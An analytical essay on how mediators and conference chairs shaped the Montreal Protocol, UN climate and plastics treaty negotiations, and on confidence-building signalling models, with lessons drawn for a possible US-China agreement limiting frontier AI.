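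At the end of the Vienna conference, the United States and its allies proposed a separate resolution asking UNEP to hold a workshop on the facts and then reopen talks aimed at a binding protocol by 1987. European industry opposed the resolution, but pressure from Tolba and support from several European governments helped it pass, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019).

The workshop's first part, in Rome in May 1986, settled very little. UNEP had sent more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies. The experts could not agree on how fast CFC use would grow, so they adopted a range of 0 to 5% a year for modelling, as UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986) records. Over the 65 years of the forecasts, that range runs from no growth to a 24-fold increase.

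The second part, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, was more useful. Benedick told participants that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. According to one paper's calculations, neither the spray-can ban nor the European cap would do much to limit the build-up of chlorine. If a treaty banned only some uses, manufacturers could sell CFCs for others, and the European cap was well above actual production. A scientist summing up the evidence pointed out that ozone responds to the total amount of chlorine, whatever product it came from, which favoured a limit on the total. Ingrid Kökeritz of Sweden suggested measuring each country's use as its production plus imports minus exports, and another participant proposed calling this "consumption". The treaty later adopted both the measure and the name.

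The Leesburg workshop gave both sides a reason to drop their 1985 proposals without accepting the other's, though it did not settle how much to cut. Four days after it ended, the main American industry group issued a statement giving up its total opposition to controls, according to papers attached to Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits Benedick with using the workshop to persuade sceptical companies, but the industry group had probably begun preparing its statement before the workshop ended.

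### Tolba's draft

Bargaining resumed in Geneva in December 1986 with several rival texts. The United States proposed a freeze followed by phased cuts of up to 95%. Canada wanted national limits based mostly on the size of each economy, and the European Community offered to hold production of two CFCs at about its 1986 level. Winfried Lang of Austria, who chaired the talks, listed what the proposals had in common in an informal note, which UNEP included in its *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). By the spring of 1987, Lang's text contained a first cut of between 10 and 50%, in brackets and with no date.

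Tolba first took part personally in the third round, in late April. The American deputy secretary of state had urged him to do so in February, according to Negroponte's memorandum *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (1987). UNEP had just brought together the main ozone modellers, who ran nine scenarios through their separate models and got similar results. Tolba told delegates that they could no longer cite scientific disagreement as a reason to do nothing. He called for a freeze in 1990, then cuts of 20% every two years, reaching zero in 2000 (UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987)).

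Tolba then met privately with a small group of delegation heads from the United States, Britain, Denmark, Belgium, the European Commission, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union and Japan. No developing country was represented. The draft he issued afterwards was much weaker than his opening proposal but very close to the final treaty.

| Term | Tolba's opening proposal | Tolba's draft, April 1987 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
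| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at 1986 levels | 1990 | Within two years of entry into force | Mid-1989, six months after entry into force |
| First cut | 20% in 1992 | 20%, two years after the freeze | 20% in mid-1993 |
| Second cut | 20% more every two years | 30% more, six years after entry into force if a majority approved, or after eight years unless two-thirds objected | 30% more in mid-1998, unless two-thirds objected |
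| After that | Zero in 2000 | Parties to decide | Parties to decide |
| Chemicals | CFCs, with halons (used in fire extinguishers) also to be reduced | Three CFCs, with two more in brackets | Five CFCs; a freeze only for three halons |

The two options for the second cut can lead to different results when the parties disagree. Suppose 30 states have joined (an invented number) and only 12 want the cut. It fails if it needs a majority, but it goes ahead if blocking it takes two-thirds of the parties, because the 18 opponents are two votes short. The Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, an American policy paper from May 1987, reports that the European Community and Japan preferred the majority vote. Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand preferred the automatic cut, as did Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection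 Agency. According to Negroponte, Thomas wanted a firm schedule to give companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. The final treaty adopted the automatic cut but made it harder to cancel by requiring that the objectors also account for two-thirds of consumption.

No delegation formally accepted Tolba's draft. Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand indicated it might be too weak, while the European Community, the Soviet Union and Japan thought it might be too strong. Some delegates also had to consult their capitals first. The Americans had instructions to bring back a bracketed text for review and not to agree to specific terms at that session, according to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper* (1987). Benedick said only that his government would study the details.

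But Negroponte reported general agreement that the text was probably close to the eventual protocol. Tolba asked governments for written comments by 19 June and called the small group back at the end of that month. Officials could use the draft as the starting point for their own debates without having to defend a concession. In Washington, the policy paper framed most of the main choices as whether to accept, change or add to what it called the "Chairman's text". Some agencies wanted no second cut at all. Negroponte warned that the press had already welcomed the text as a tentative accord, so departing significantly from it would be politically damaging.

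Tolba's numbers were already in an American strategy that the National Security Council had written before the April session: a freeze, an automatic 20% cut within four years of entry into force, and a cut of up to 50% within eight to ten years. The secretary of state, George Shultz, told a colleague in June that agreement was within reach "largely on U.S. terms". Shultz had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to stop other agencies from weakening the American position, but Tolba's numbers clearly resembled the American ones. Tolba's contribution was to put them in a text that did not come from Washington and to get reluctant governments to keep discussing it.

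### A compromise that neither side could propose

The parties also had to decide what to measure. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It argued that "what was not produced, could not be emitted", and that a few factories were easier to watch than millions of users. But Europe exported about 40% of its output, according to the American negotiator Robert Reinstein in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Suppose Europe made 100 units and used 60 of them. If a treaty halved its production, Europe could stop exporting and keep all 50 units. Its own use would fall by only a sixth, while its foreign customers would lose their whole supply from Europe.

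The United States therefore wanted to limit consumption. Reinstein says that he and a friend at the European Commission worked out over dinner that the treaty could limit both production and consumption. Neither could propose this, because their instructions were to hold firm. They asked Kökeritz to propose it, and then both said it was interesting and they would take it home. UNEP's report of the session confirms that a formula based on Swedish and European proposals won wide acceptance, but it does not mention the dinner. The European Community had already told the session that it might accept controls on imports as well as production, so the gap was perhaps narrower than Reinstein remembers.

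Without Tolba's involvement, Sweden did what a mediator can usefully do when two governments see the same solution but neither can risk suggesting it first. Reinstein then had to overcome objections from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which no outside mediator could have done for him, and he managed it only during the final week in Montreal.

### The chemical companies

Tolba later described his talks with industry in UNEP's *Protecting our atmosphere for generations to come*, a booklet for the treaty's 25th anniversary. He invited some chief executives for informal consultations, and the Americans told him they were one to two years from developing substitutes for CFCs. He passed this on to the Europeans with the Americans present. Both sides then agreed to halve CFC production and use by 2000.

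If this is accurate, Tolba helped to reveal important private information. European companies would have been reluctant to accept cuts if they thought substitutes were impossible, and they would also have wanted to know whether their competitors were about to take the market. Tolba had publicly asked for zero production by 2000, so he had a motive to make substitutes sound close. Having the Americans in the room made the claim more believable, because they could have contradicted him. But they also had a stake in the outcome, since a company that is ahead on substitutes gains when a treaty restricts the old product.

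Reinstein supports parts of the account. He agrees that American companies, notably DuPont, were working on alternatives, and that the British company ICI did not have them yet. He also confirms that companies were closely involved, and remembers industry experts sitting behind him to answer technical questions. But he does not describe Tolba's meeting with the executives, and he credits the compromise on measurement to direct contact between the two sides.

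The timing in Tolba's version is also doubtful. He wrote 25 years later and misdated the Vienna Convention by a year. In his telling, the European Community opposed any reduction in early 1987, but it came to the April session already proposing an automatic 20% cut. In May the American industry still officially opposed even that cut, although it said informally that it could accept it. Shultz wrote in June that companies could manage the first 20% with existing products, but that the next 30% would need new ones, for which they would have 8 to 12 years. The executives may have meant that they would soon have a chemical that worked in the laboratory, rather than factories that could supply the world.

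DuPont's chairman refused in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*). Between the refusal and the announcement, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. So the largest commercial change came after the treaty and after new evidence of damage. Tolba's meeting may well have made the Europeans more willing to accept a 50% cut, but it probably did not secure their agreement by itself.

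### Terms that brought other countries in

Developing countries used very little of these chemicals and had hardly taken part. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) noted that China and India were absent from the first round. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg per person a year. Tolba says this took three-quarters of countries out of the negotiation. The grace period made agreement easier in 1987 but postponed the question of who would pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes.

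To discourage countries from staying out, the protocol banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties. It also provided for limits on products that contained them, such as refrigerators, and for a study of whether to restrict products merely made with them, such as computer chips. A country that stayed out but made equivalent cuts would be exempt. Reinstein had South Korea particularly in mind, because without these limits a Korean company could have kept using cheap CFCs and undercut American refrigerator makers. A trade lawyer told negotiators that such restrictions could be legal under the world trade rules of the time, which allowed exceptions to protect health. Reinstein says the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because everybody eventually joined.

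The large producers also wanted assurance that they would not have to act alone. The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 parties had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The United States and the European Community together accounted for about 75% of that consumption, so the treaty could not start without at least one of them, and in practice it needed both. Unlike Ramaker's later list of 44 states, the consumption threshold protected the large producers without letting a small one block the treaty.

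The parties could also tighten the cuts quickly. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could decide. The decision bound all parties, including those who voted against it, and took effect six months after notification without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records how the parties used the faster procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992, five years after the first agreement, they brought that forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

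By June 1990, 60 parties accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption, but China and India, with over a third of the world's people, had not joined (Tolba, 1990, *Statement by Mostafa K. Tolba*). Both wanted money to help them switch. In May the United States had said it would oppose any requirement for additional aid (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Tolba proposed that UNEP estimate the costs, and he later negotiated behind closed doors with the heads of delegation and the British minister chairing the London conference. The parties agreed in London to set up a fund, which could grow by up to $80 million in its first three years if China and India joined. Donors and recipients each held seven of the 14 seats on the committee that ran it. By November 2023 contributions had reached $5 billion (Stimson Center, 2024, *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*).

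### Was it the mediation?

Tolba had headed UNEP since 1975, so governments had the same mediator when they failed to agree on cuts in 1985 and when they succeeded in 1987. Mediation therefore cannot explain the whole difference. By the time he joined the talks in April 1987, the Europeans had already accepted a freeze and a 20% cut. His draft probably mattered most for the further 30% cut, which the Europeans agreed to consider at that session. His later work on the fund also helped bring in countries that the 1987 terms had not attracted.

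The other explanations are partly right, and some of them have a counterpart in AI.

Substitutes helped, but they weren't cheap, and those ready in 1987 were enough only for the first cut. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop the rest. The parallel with AI is weak because a refrigerator's owner doesn't care which chemical keeps food cold, whereas many buyers of frontier AI want the capability that an agreement would limit. A narrower model might do some of the same work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but it would not give a government the strategic lead it hoped for.

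Having few producers made the deal easier. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers, most of them in allied countries. Frontier AI is concentrated too, but its two leading countries are strategic rivals. That concentration may also be harder to maintain, because a thief can copy a trained model far more easily than a chemical plant.

Negotiators could count CFCs in tonnes and compare different chemicals by how much ozone each destroyed. Scientists provisionally estimated in 1987 that a kilogram of one halon did as much damage as ten of CFC-11. Computation can be counted too, but it would be a less stable unit for an AI treaty because algorithms keep improving. Limits on a measurable quantity can still be hard to verify. American officials thought inspections for hidden CFC factories would be expensive and probably ineffective. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions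 of CFC-11, which investigators later traced to illegal production in China. Emissions from any country leave a trace in the atmosphere, but AI training leaves nothing comparable.

American pressure is probably the strongest rival explanation. A court order required the Environmental Protection Agency to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. Bills in Congress would have cut American use by up to 95%, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with a cut of at least half. Without a treaty, American companies would have faced strict rules at home while their foreign competitors faced none, so they had good reason to want one. The closest AI counterpart would be an American law that restricted American labs whether or not China agreed. Such a law might make the labs want an international agreement, but many in Washington would see it as giving up a strategic lead, which was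 not a serious worry with refrigerants.

Governments had also come to agree that CFCs were dangerous, even while they argued about how much to cut them. Without that agreement, the companies would have faced much less pressure. Governments have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor give more credit to what happened after 1987. The International Science Council summarises their view as being that people have paid too little attention to how Montreal's institutions helped the parties experiment and learn. This fits how quickly the parties tightened the cuts, and it may be the most useful lesson for AI, since any compute threshold would soon need changing.

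But speed is a serious objection. The essay *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* praises governments for negotiating the Montreal Protocol within two years, but warns that AI moves too fast for policymakers to adjust. Even the protocol's quick procedure took at least about a year, because parties had to circulate a proposal six months before a meeting and then wait another six months for the decision to take effect. Finke assumes that the American lead in AI is shorter than that.

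## The climate talks: chairs' texts under the consensus rule

Parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the ozone limits by a two-thirds vote. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, which has nearly 200 parties, a decision passes only if no party formally objects. This consensus rule applies by default, because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule and their annual conference (the Conference of the Parties, or COP) runs on draft rules of procedure without one. In November 2026 they again discussed how to take decisions, failed to reach consensus, and moved the item to the next conference's agenda, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

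### What the rule does to a chair

The chair decides whether consensus exists, usually by asking for objections, looking round the hall and bringing down a gavel. A chair can do this before a delegation has had time to ask to speak, or can rule that a lone objection doesn't prevent consensus. But delegations can retaliate. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president gavelled through a package that Russia wanted to contest. The following June, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus blocked the agenda of one of the convention's working bodies throughout a two-week session.

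Nearly 200 delegations are also too many to bargain in one room, since a single round of three-minute speeches takes about ten hours. Chairs therefore invite perhaps 20 or 30 of them to a smaller meeting, but those left out may reject the result because they had no part in it, even if the terms suit them.

Any party may propose wording, and the parties must receive the text of a new protocol six months before the conference that adopts it. Chairs can offer their own text only if the parties tolerate it, and many parties distrust anything they did not write. The heading of UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) is meant to satisfy both those who think the presidency should be in charge and those who think the parties should.

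### Tallberg on why parties give chairs power

The Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg set out the main theory of why states give chairs power in *The Power of the Chair* (2010). He argues that large negotiations without a chair break down in predictable ways. Parties table more proposals than anyone can handle. They hide the least they would accept, so they may miss a deal that all of them would prefer to no agreement. Nobody can speak for the group to outsiders. States therefore let a chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent them.

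A chair controls procedure and learns in private meetings what each party could accept. Tallberg thinks chairs use these advantages over everyone else to make agreement more likely, but also to pull the result towards their own preferences when several deals are possible.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem about go-betweens assumes that the parties can talk to each other directly. Two governments can do that, but a fortnight is too short for 200 to do it, so the theorem is less of a problem for this account than it might appear.

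Tallberg also describes limits on a chair's influence. Under consensus, a chair can choose only among deals that every party prefers to no deal, so the chair has fewer options as the number of parties grows. States may tolerate some self-interest from a chair when the office rotates, since each gets a turn, but an elected chair who seems partial will probably lose their confidence. His evidence comes mostly from case studies, in which it is hard to tell a skilful chair from a lucky one. The climate talks help a little, because one chair presided over both a failure and a success, and two chairs offered similar terms a year apart.

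### Six conferences

| Conference | Who held the draft | Who had seen it | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Raúl Estrada of Argentina, who had chaired the talks since 1995 | All parties had worked on earlier versions | Rules for emissions trading, forests and penalties |
| The Hague, 2000 | Jan Pronk, the Dutch environment minister | Most delegations first saw it the evening before the last scheduled day | Everything, because the talks collapsed |
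| Bonn, 2001 | Pronk again | Parties had an earlier version for about a month | Whether penalties would be legally binding |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | The Danish government, and then a group of leaders with a different text | A few governments; most delegations saw the leaders' text only on the last night | National targets and legal force |
| Cancún, 2010 | Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister | All parties, on the last afternoon | The future of the Kyoto targets and the form of any later treaty |
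| Paris, 2015 | Laurent Fabius, France's foreign minister | All parties, through several drafts | The size of each national target and most detailed rules |

On the last night at Kyoto, Estrada took delegates through the protocol article by article. When China, India and others objected to emissions trading, he paused the session and came back with a short article that allowed trading and left the rules for later. The United States wanted an article on voluntary targets for developing countries, but he dropped it because there was no consensus for it. Both decisions helped him finish the protocol. But the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

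**The Hague and Bonn.** Pronk had to settle the rules that Estrada had postponed. In The Hague he issued a compromise on all the main disputes with about a day left. The United States and the European Union then argued through the final night over how much credit countries should get for carbon absorbed by forests and farmland, and failed to agree. Farhana Yamin, a climate lawyer quoted in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), recalls that everyone wanted a deal but the presidency ran out of time.

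Pronk succeeded in Bonn eight months later. He had circulated a full text in June, so delegations arrived knowing what they objected to. But George W. Bush had also rejected the protocol in March, and it could take effect only if industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so the protocol could no longer take effect without Russia, and it would barely reach the threshold without Japan, which had 8.5%. Russia and Japan both obtained generous forest credits. Pronk's June text probably helped, but he also had concessions to offer, and the parties feared that a second failure would kill the protocol.

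Before the Copenhagen conference, the Danish government showed its own draft to a small group of countries. The Guardian published it on the second day of the conference. Many developing countries had spent two years on the official texts, which still had many passages in brackets because countries hadn't agreed on them. They concluded that the host had been preparing to discard those texts. Yvo de Boer, then the UN's climate chief, complained afterwards that the Danish paper had wrecked two years of work.

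The deal came from a meeting of some two dozen leaders and from last-minute talks between the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The leaders set a limit of 2°C on warming and promised $100 billion a year in finance by 2020. The Americans wanted outside checks on Chinese emissions cuts, but China accepted only "international consultations and analysis" that respected its sovereignty. When the Danish prime minister gave the other delegations about an hour to consider the text, Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and several others objected, and the conference only "took note" of the accord.

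Espinosa promised in Cancún that there would be no secret Mexican text. She asked pairs of ministers, one from a rich country and one from a poor one, to consult openly on each dispute, and she released her draft to everybody at once. It contained the main terms of the Copenhagen accord. This time only Bolivia objected. Espinosa ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto, recorded Bolivia's objection and declared the text adopted.

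Similar terms failed in 2009 and passed in 2010, which is the best evidence in the climate talks that procedure matters. But procedure wasn't the only difference. Governments had had a year to get used to the terms, and many feared that another failure would end the UN process. Espinosa also faced fewer objectors than the Danish chair had, so she could take a risk that the Danish chair could not.

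**Paris.** Halfway through the conference, the parties handed Fabius a long bracketed text. He heard from delegations day and night and issued a series of drafts, each cleaner than the last. The final version said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, but American lawyers noticed that earlier drafts had said "should". "Shall" would have created a new legal duty, for which Barack Obama would probably have needed a Senate vote he could not win. After hurried talks with other delegations, the French treated the word as a copying mistake. An official read out the change among minor corrections, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted before Nicaragua could speak.

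Fabius could probably do this only because almost every government already wanted the agreement. The same manoeuvre in Copenhagen would have confirmed the suspicion that the host was cheating.

### Wide participation and strict limits

The chairs could not get nearly 200 governments to accept strict limits on their emissions. Kyoto set binding targets, but only for industrial countries, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. In Paris each country chose its own target. The agreement obliges governments to submit a plan, report on it and submit a new one every five years, but not to achieve what the plan promises.

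In an invented example of this exchange, five states each emit 100 units. Without an agreement, they would cut 12, 10, 8, 3 and 0 units. They would accept binding cuts of at most 50, 40, 30, 10 and 2 units if the others in the agreement did the same.

| Invented agreement | Cuts by the five states | Total | Added by the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12, 10, 8, 3, 0 | 33 | – |
| One binding minimum that all five accept | 12, 10, 8, 3, 2 | 35 | 2 |
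| Binding cut of 30 among the three keenest | 30, 30, 30, 3, 0 | 93 | 60 |
| Each sets its own target, and four raise theirs by 5 after comparing plans | 17, 15, 13, 8, 0 | 53 | 20 |

The least willing state sets the common minimum, a result that the political scientist Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious programme. The club of three achieves far more, as long as factories do not move to the two states outside it. The Montreal Protocol discouraged such moves with trade restrictions, which the Paris Agreement lacks. Self-chosen targets help only if comparison and criticism lead governments to do more than they otherwise would.

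It is uncertain whether the talks have lowered emissions. According to the 2026 draft, expected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries carry out their plans fully. The draft also mentions the large fall in the cost of renewable energy, which would have lowered emissions under any treaty. It projects that warming will exceed 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the agreement's two limits.

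### The announcement that came first

China and the United States had clashed in Copenhagen. In 2014 their officials negotiated in private for about nine months, without a mediator, and on 12 November Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. By around 2030, China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising and get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources.

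Neither promise was legally binding, and neither government had to adopt the other's kind of target. But the two largest emitters had ended the expectation that only rich countries would take on commitments. They expressed this change by adding "in light of different national circumstances" to the convention's language about different responsibilities. The next COP used the phrase a month later, and it appears in both the Paris Agreement and the 2026 draft.

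The announcement removed the dispute most likely to block a worldwide text, which no chair had been able to do in the previous two decades. It was only one source of the Paris design, since governments had agreed in 2013 to prepare national contributions and the European Union had published its target in October 2014.

The American half did not last. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it left in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within months. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a year later he ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention as well. Obama had joined Paris on his own authority, so his successor could leave the same way. A Senate vote might have made leaving more awkward but would not have prevented it, since Trump also took the United States out of the INF Treaty, which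 the Senate had approved.

### Plastics: a chair's text that pleased nobody

Governments agreed in 2022 to write a treaty on plastic pollution within two years. They mainly disagree about whether it should limit how much plastic the world makes. Many countries want such limits, while oil producers want it to deal mainly with waste.

At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, replaced a heavily bracketed draft with his own text, which left out limits on plastic production. Dozens of countries that wanted a strong treaty rejected it at once, and some oil producers also disliked it. A second version, issued in the early hours of 15 August, also failed to win consensus, and the talks ended without an agreed basis for further work.

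Vayas later resigned, and the parties elected Julio Cordano of Chile as chair in February 2026. That June, *Traité plastique : intersession Nairobi du 30 juin 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026) described a meeting planned for Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July as the chance to revive the talks. Cordano's draft is an informal "Aid to Negotiations", which he has avoided calling a treaty text. He revised it in December after talking to governments. Ocean Conservancy, a campaign group, objects in its press release *A Gut Punch* to an exemption for hydrocarbons, the raw material of most plastics. Small meetings have again drawn complaints. Some who want a strong agreement say they have been excluded, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*.

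In October, Cordano thought a deal was possible when formal talks resume in March 2027 (CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). But countries were still divided over production limits in December (KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*), so Cordano's more tactful drafting has so far changed the tone of the talks more than the parties' positions.

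### Two chairs in Antalya

Turkey and Australia both wanted to host the 2026 climate conference, COP31. They agreed to split the job, a first for these conferences. Under the UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025), a Turkish minister would be COP president, while an Australian "President of Negotiations" would have "exclusive authority" over the negotiations and produce the draft texts. If the two countries disagreed, they would consult until both were satisfied, and the document names nobody to break a tie.

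Chris Bowen, the Australian President of Negotiations at COP31, chose to stake a good deal on a "cover decision", a broad political statement that a COP does not need to finish its work. He issued a first draft on 16 November, much earlier than usual, after receiving more than 500 pages of submissions on behalf of over 160 countries. The draft was closer to a rolling text without the brackets than to a compromise, and it included a call from some developing countries for rich ones to reach net zero emissions within about three years. Bowen explained that he could not ignore what parties had told him, and that anything without consensus would be removed later (UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026)).

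By the end, the draft had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels and little new finance. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that at least 32 countries, including the EU and Britain, rejected it on 22 November. Many poorer countries were unhappy about the money but willing to accept the text. Headlines about a total collapse were wrong, because governments agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to the presidency's figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

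Divided chairing caused some confusion. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy network critical of rich countries, cite unnamed sources who describe delegations lobbying the Australians and then the Turks. One frustrated negotiator apparently suggested that Turkey take over the negotiations. Several groups of developing countries said nobody had consulted them for the last two or three days. On the final afternoon the talks' Turkish president, Murat Kurum, was chairing a debate on a text whose drafting Bowen had led. Kurum let the EU speak and then interrupted Ghana's minister a minute into her statement for the African Group (The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026)).

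None of this seems to have decided the outcome. According to the COP Observatory, everyone entered that session knowing the text would fail. Brazil chaired the previous conference alone and could not get agreement on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels either. Bowen blamed the parties' red lines, and Paul Watkinson, a former EU negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the presidency had lost a political bet on the cover decision. A single chair might have kept more goodwill, but would have faced the same incompatible demands.

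Antalya and Geneva also complicate Underdal's law, which predicts that governments wanting more will accept a weak text if it is all they can get. In both places, such governments refused one. Catherine Abreu, director of the International Climate Politics Hub, told Carbon Brief that rejection was necessary to protect goals already agreed. A drafter who removes everything the least willing party dislikes can therefore lose the support of governments that want more.

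### Two powers or two hundred

Most of these procedural lessons concern a worldwide AI agreement. A chair of global talks would need to show drafts to everyone, draw small groups from all the blocs and decide what to do about a lone objector. None of this would help much in talks between the United States and China, because no chair could overrule either country's objection.

The two governments could announce limits on themselves without anyone else's consent, as they did for emissions in 2014. If they wanted other countries to accept the same limits, they would risk repeating Copenhagen, where a few powers settled the terms and expected the rest to approve them overnight. A worldwide body could follow, but if it worked by consensus, it would struggle to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved.

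The choice between "shall" and "should" also matters for a deal between the United States and China, because it can determine whether the agreement needs Senate approval. An agreement that avoids the Senate is easier for an American president to join, but China has seen the United States withdraw from two such agreements, on climate and on Iran's nuclear programme.

Self-chosen targets are a poor model for a race between two powers. A country that sets itself a weak climate target saves some money and all countries share the harm, but with a weak limit on frontier AI it may gain the lead its rival fears. The rival then has little reason to keep a stricter limit. The two limits need not be identical, since the American and Chinese climate targets of 2014 were quite different in kind. But each side would have to accept the other's limit in return for its own, and be able to check that the other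 is keeping to it.

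## Confidence-building measures: what makes a small step informative

Rivals that cannot yet agree on a limit may still agree to announce large military exercises or maintain an emergency hotline. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) distinguish such confidence-building measures from arms control, which relies on agreed limits and reductions. They think it may be too early to limit military AI because governments are still deciding what they want from it. They point to confidence-building measures as another tool.

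The measures also differ from verification. Foreign officers who watch an exercise can count the tanks, but the count cannot show that anyone broke a rule unless the parties have agreed on a maximum.

Most of these measures are one of four kinds. Communication gives the sides a channel for questions and warnings. Notice means announcing an activity before it starts, and observation means letting the other side watch. Self-restraint means pausing an activity while keeping the ability to resume it.

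Some confidence-building measures are useful even between sworn enemies, since neither side gains from an accidental war. Persuading a rival that one's intentions are peaceful is harder, because a hostile state would also want to appear peaceful.

### When a step reveals intentions

The central result of Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A step is then informative because a state that planned to cheat later would find it too costly. As an inequality,

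B₁ − C₁ < 0 < B₂ − C₂

where B is what a state expects to gain from being trusted afterwards, C is what the step costs it, 1 stands for a would-be cheat and 2 for an honest state.

A would-be cheat gives up more by showing restraint than a party that intends to cooperate does. Both lose equally if the rival takes advantage of their restraint, but the would-be cheat also gives up the chance it wanted to take advantage of the rival now.

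Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states will later decide whether to keep to a limit on AI training. An honest state gets 20 points if both states keep to the limit and 10 if it alone breaks the limit. For a would-be cheat, those two payoffs are swapped. Either kind of state loses 10 points if it alone keeps to the limit and gets nothing if both break it. Before that decision, each state can take a first step, such as opening some data centres to visitors. The payoffs from this step follow the same pattern but are smaller or larger. Each state thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is honest.

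Suppose the first step is worth 60% as much as the later agreement. An honest state that takes it has a one-in-four chance of gaining 12 points now and 20 later, and a three-in-four chance of losing 6, for an average gain of 3.5 points. The table gives the other averages, assuming each side treats the step as proof of honesty.

| Size of first step, compared with the later agreement | Honest state: takes it / holds back | Would-be cheat: takes it / holds back | Who takes it |
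| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.5 / 0.5 | 4 / 1 | Both, so it proves little |
| 60% | 3.5 / 1.5 | 2 / 3 | Only the honest state |
| 120% | 2 / 3 | −1 / 6 | Neither |

With payoffs in these proportions, which match those in Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a step separates the two kinds of state when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

where t is the chance that the other state is honest, here below one half, and α is the size of the step compared with the later agreement. The upper bound is always higher than the lower one. That is why Kydd concludes that honest states can find a suitable first step however little they trust each other. But the range gets narrow. If t is one in four, α can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, while if t is one in ten, it has to be between 20% and 25%. Governments would have to find that range without being able to measure t.

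Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play it as a game for money. As predicted, honest pairs did best with steps of intermediate size. Honest players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the step was small and nearly 85% when it was large, so large steps were better evidence of honesty. But even at the best size, only a little over 40% of honest pairs went on to cooperate, and with high initial trust the figure peaked at 54%. In most conditions, the model predicted that all of them would cooperate. Many players remained too suspicious after seeing a partner cooperate. Experienced officials might judge better than students, though they also have more to lose.

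### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's speech

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a programme of such steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side publicly announces a conciliatory act and invites the other to respond, without making the act conditional on a response. Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, also require the initiator to vary the acts, keep them unpredictable and continue for a long time even if the rival does nothing. The initiator takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

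These two requirements conflict. A state that plans to cheat loses little by taking a step it can easily reverse, so by Kydd's condition such a step is weak evidence. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021) cites a related problem raised by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states. The temptation to cheat grows as the exchanges get larger, and nothing in Osgood's plan ensures that a state reliable on small matters will be reliable on large ones.

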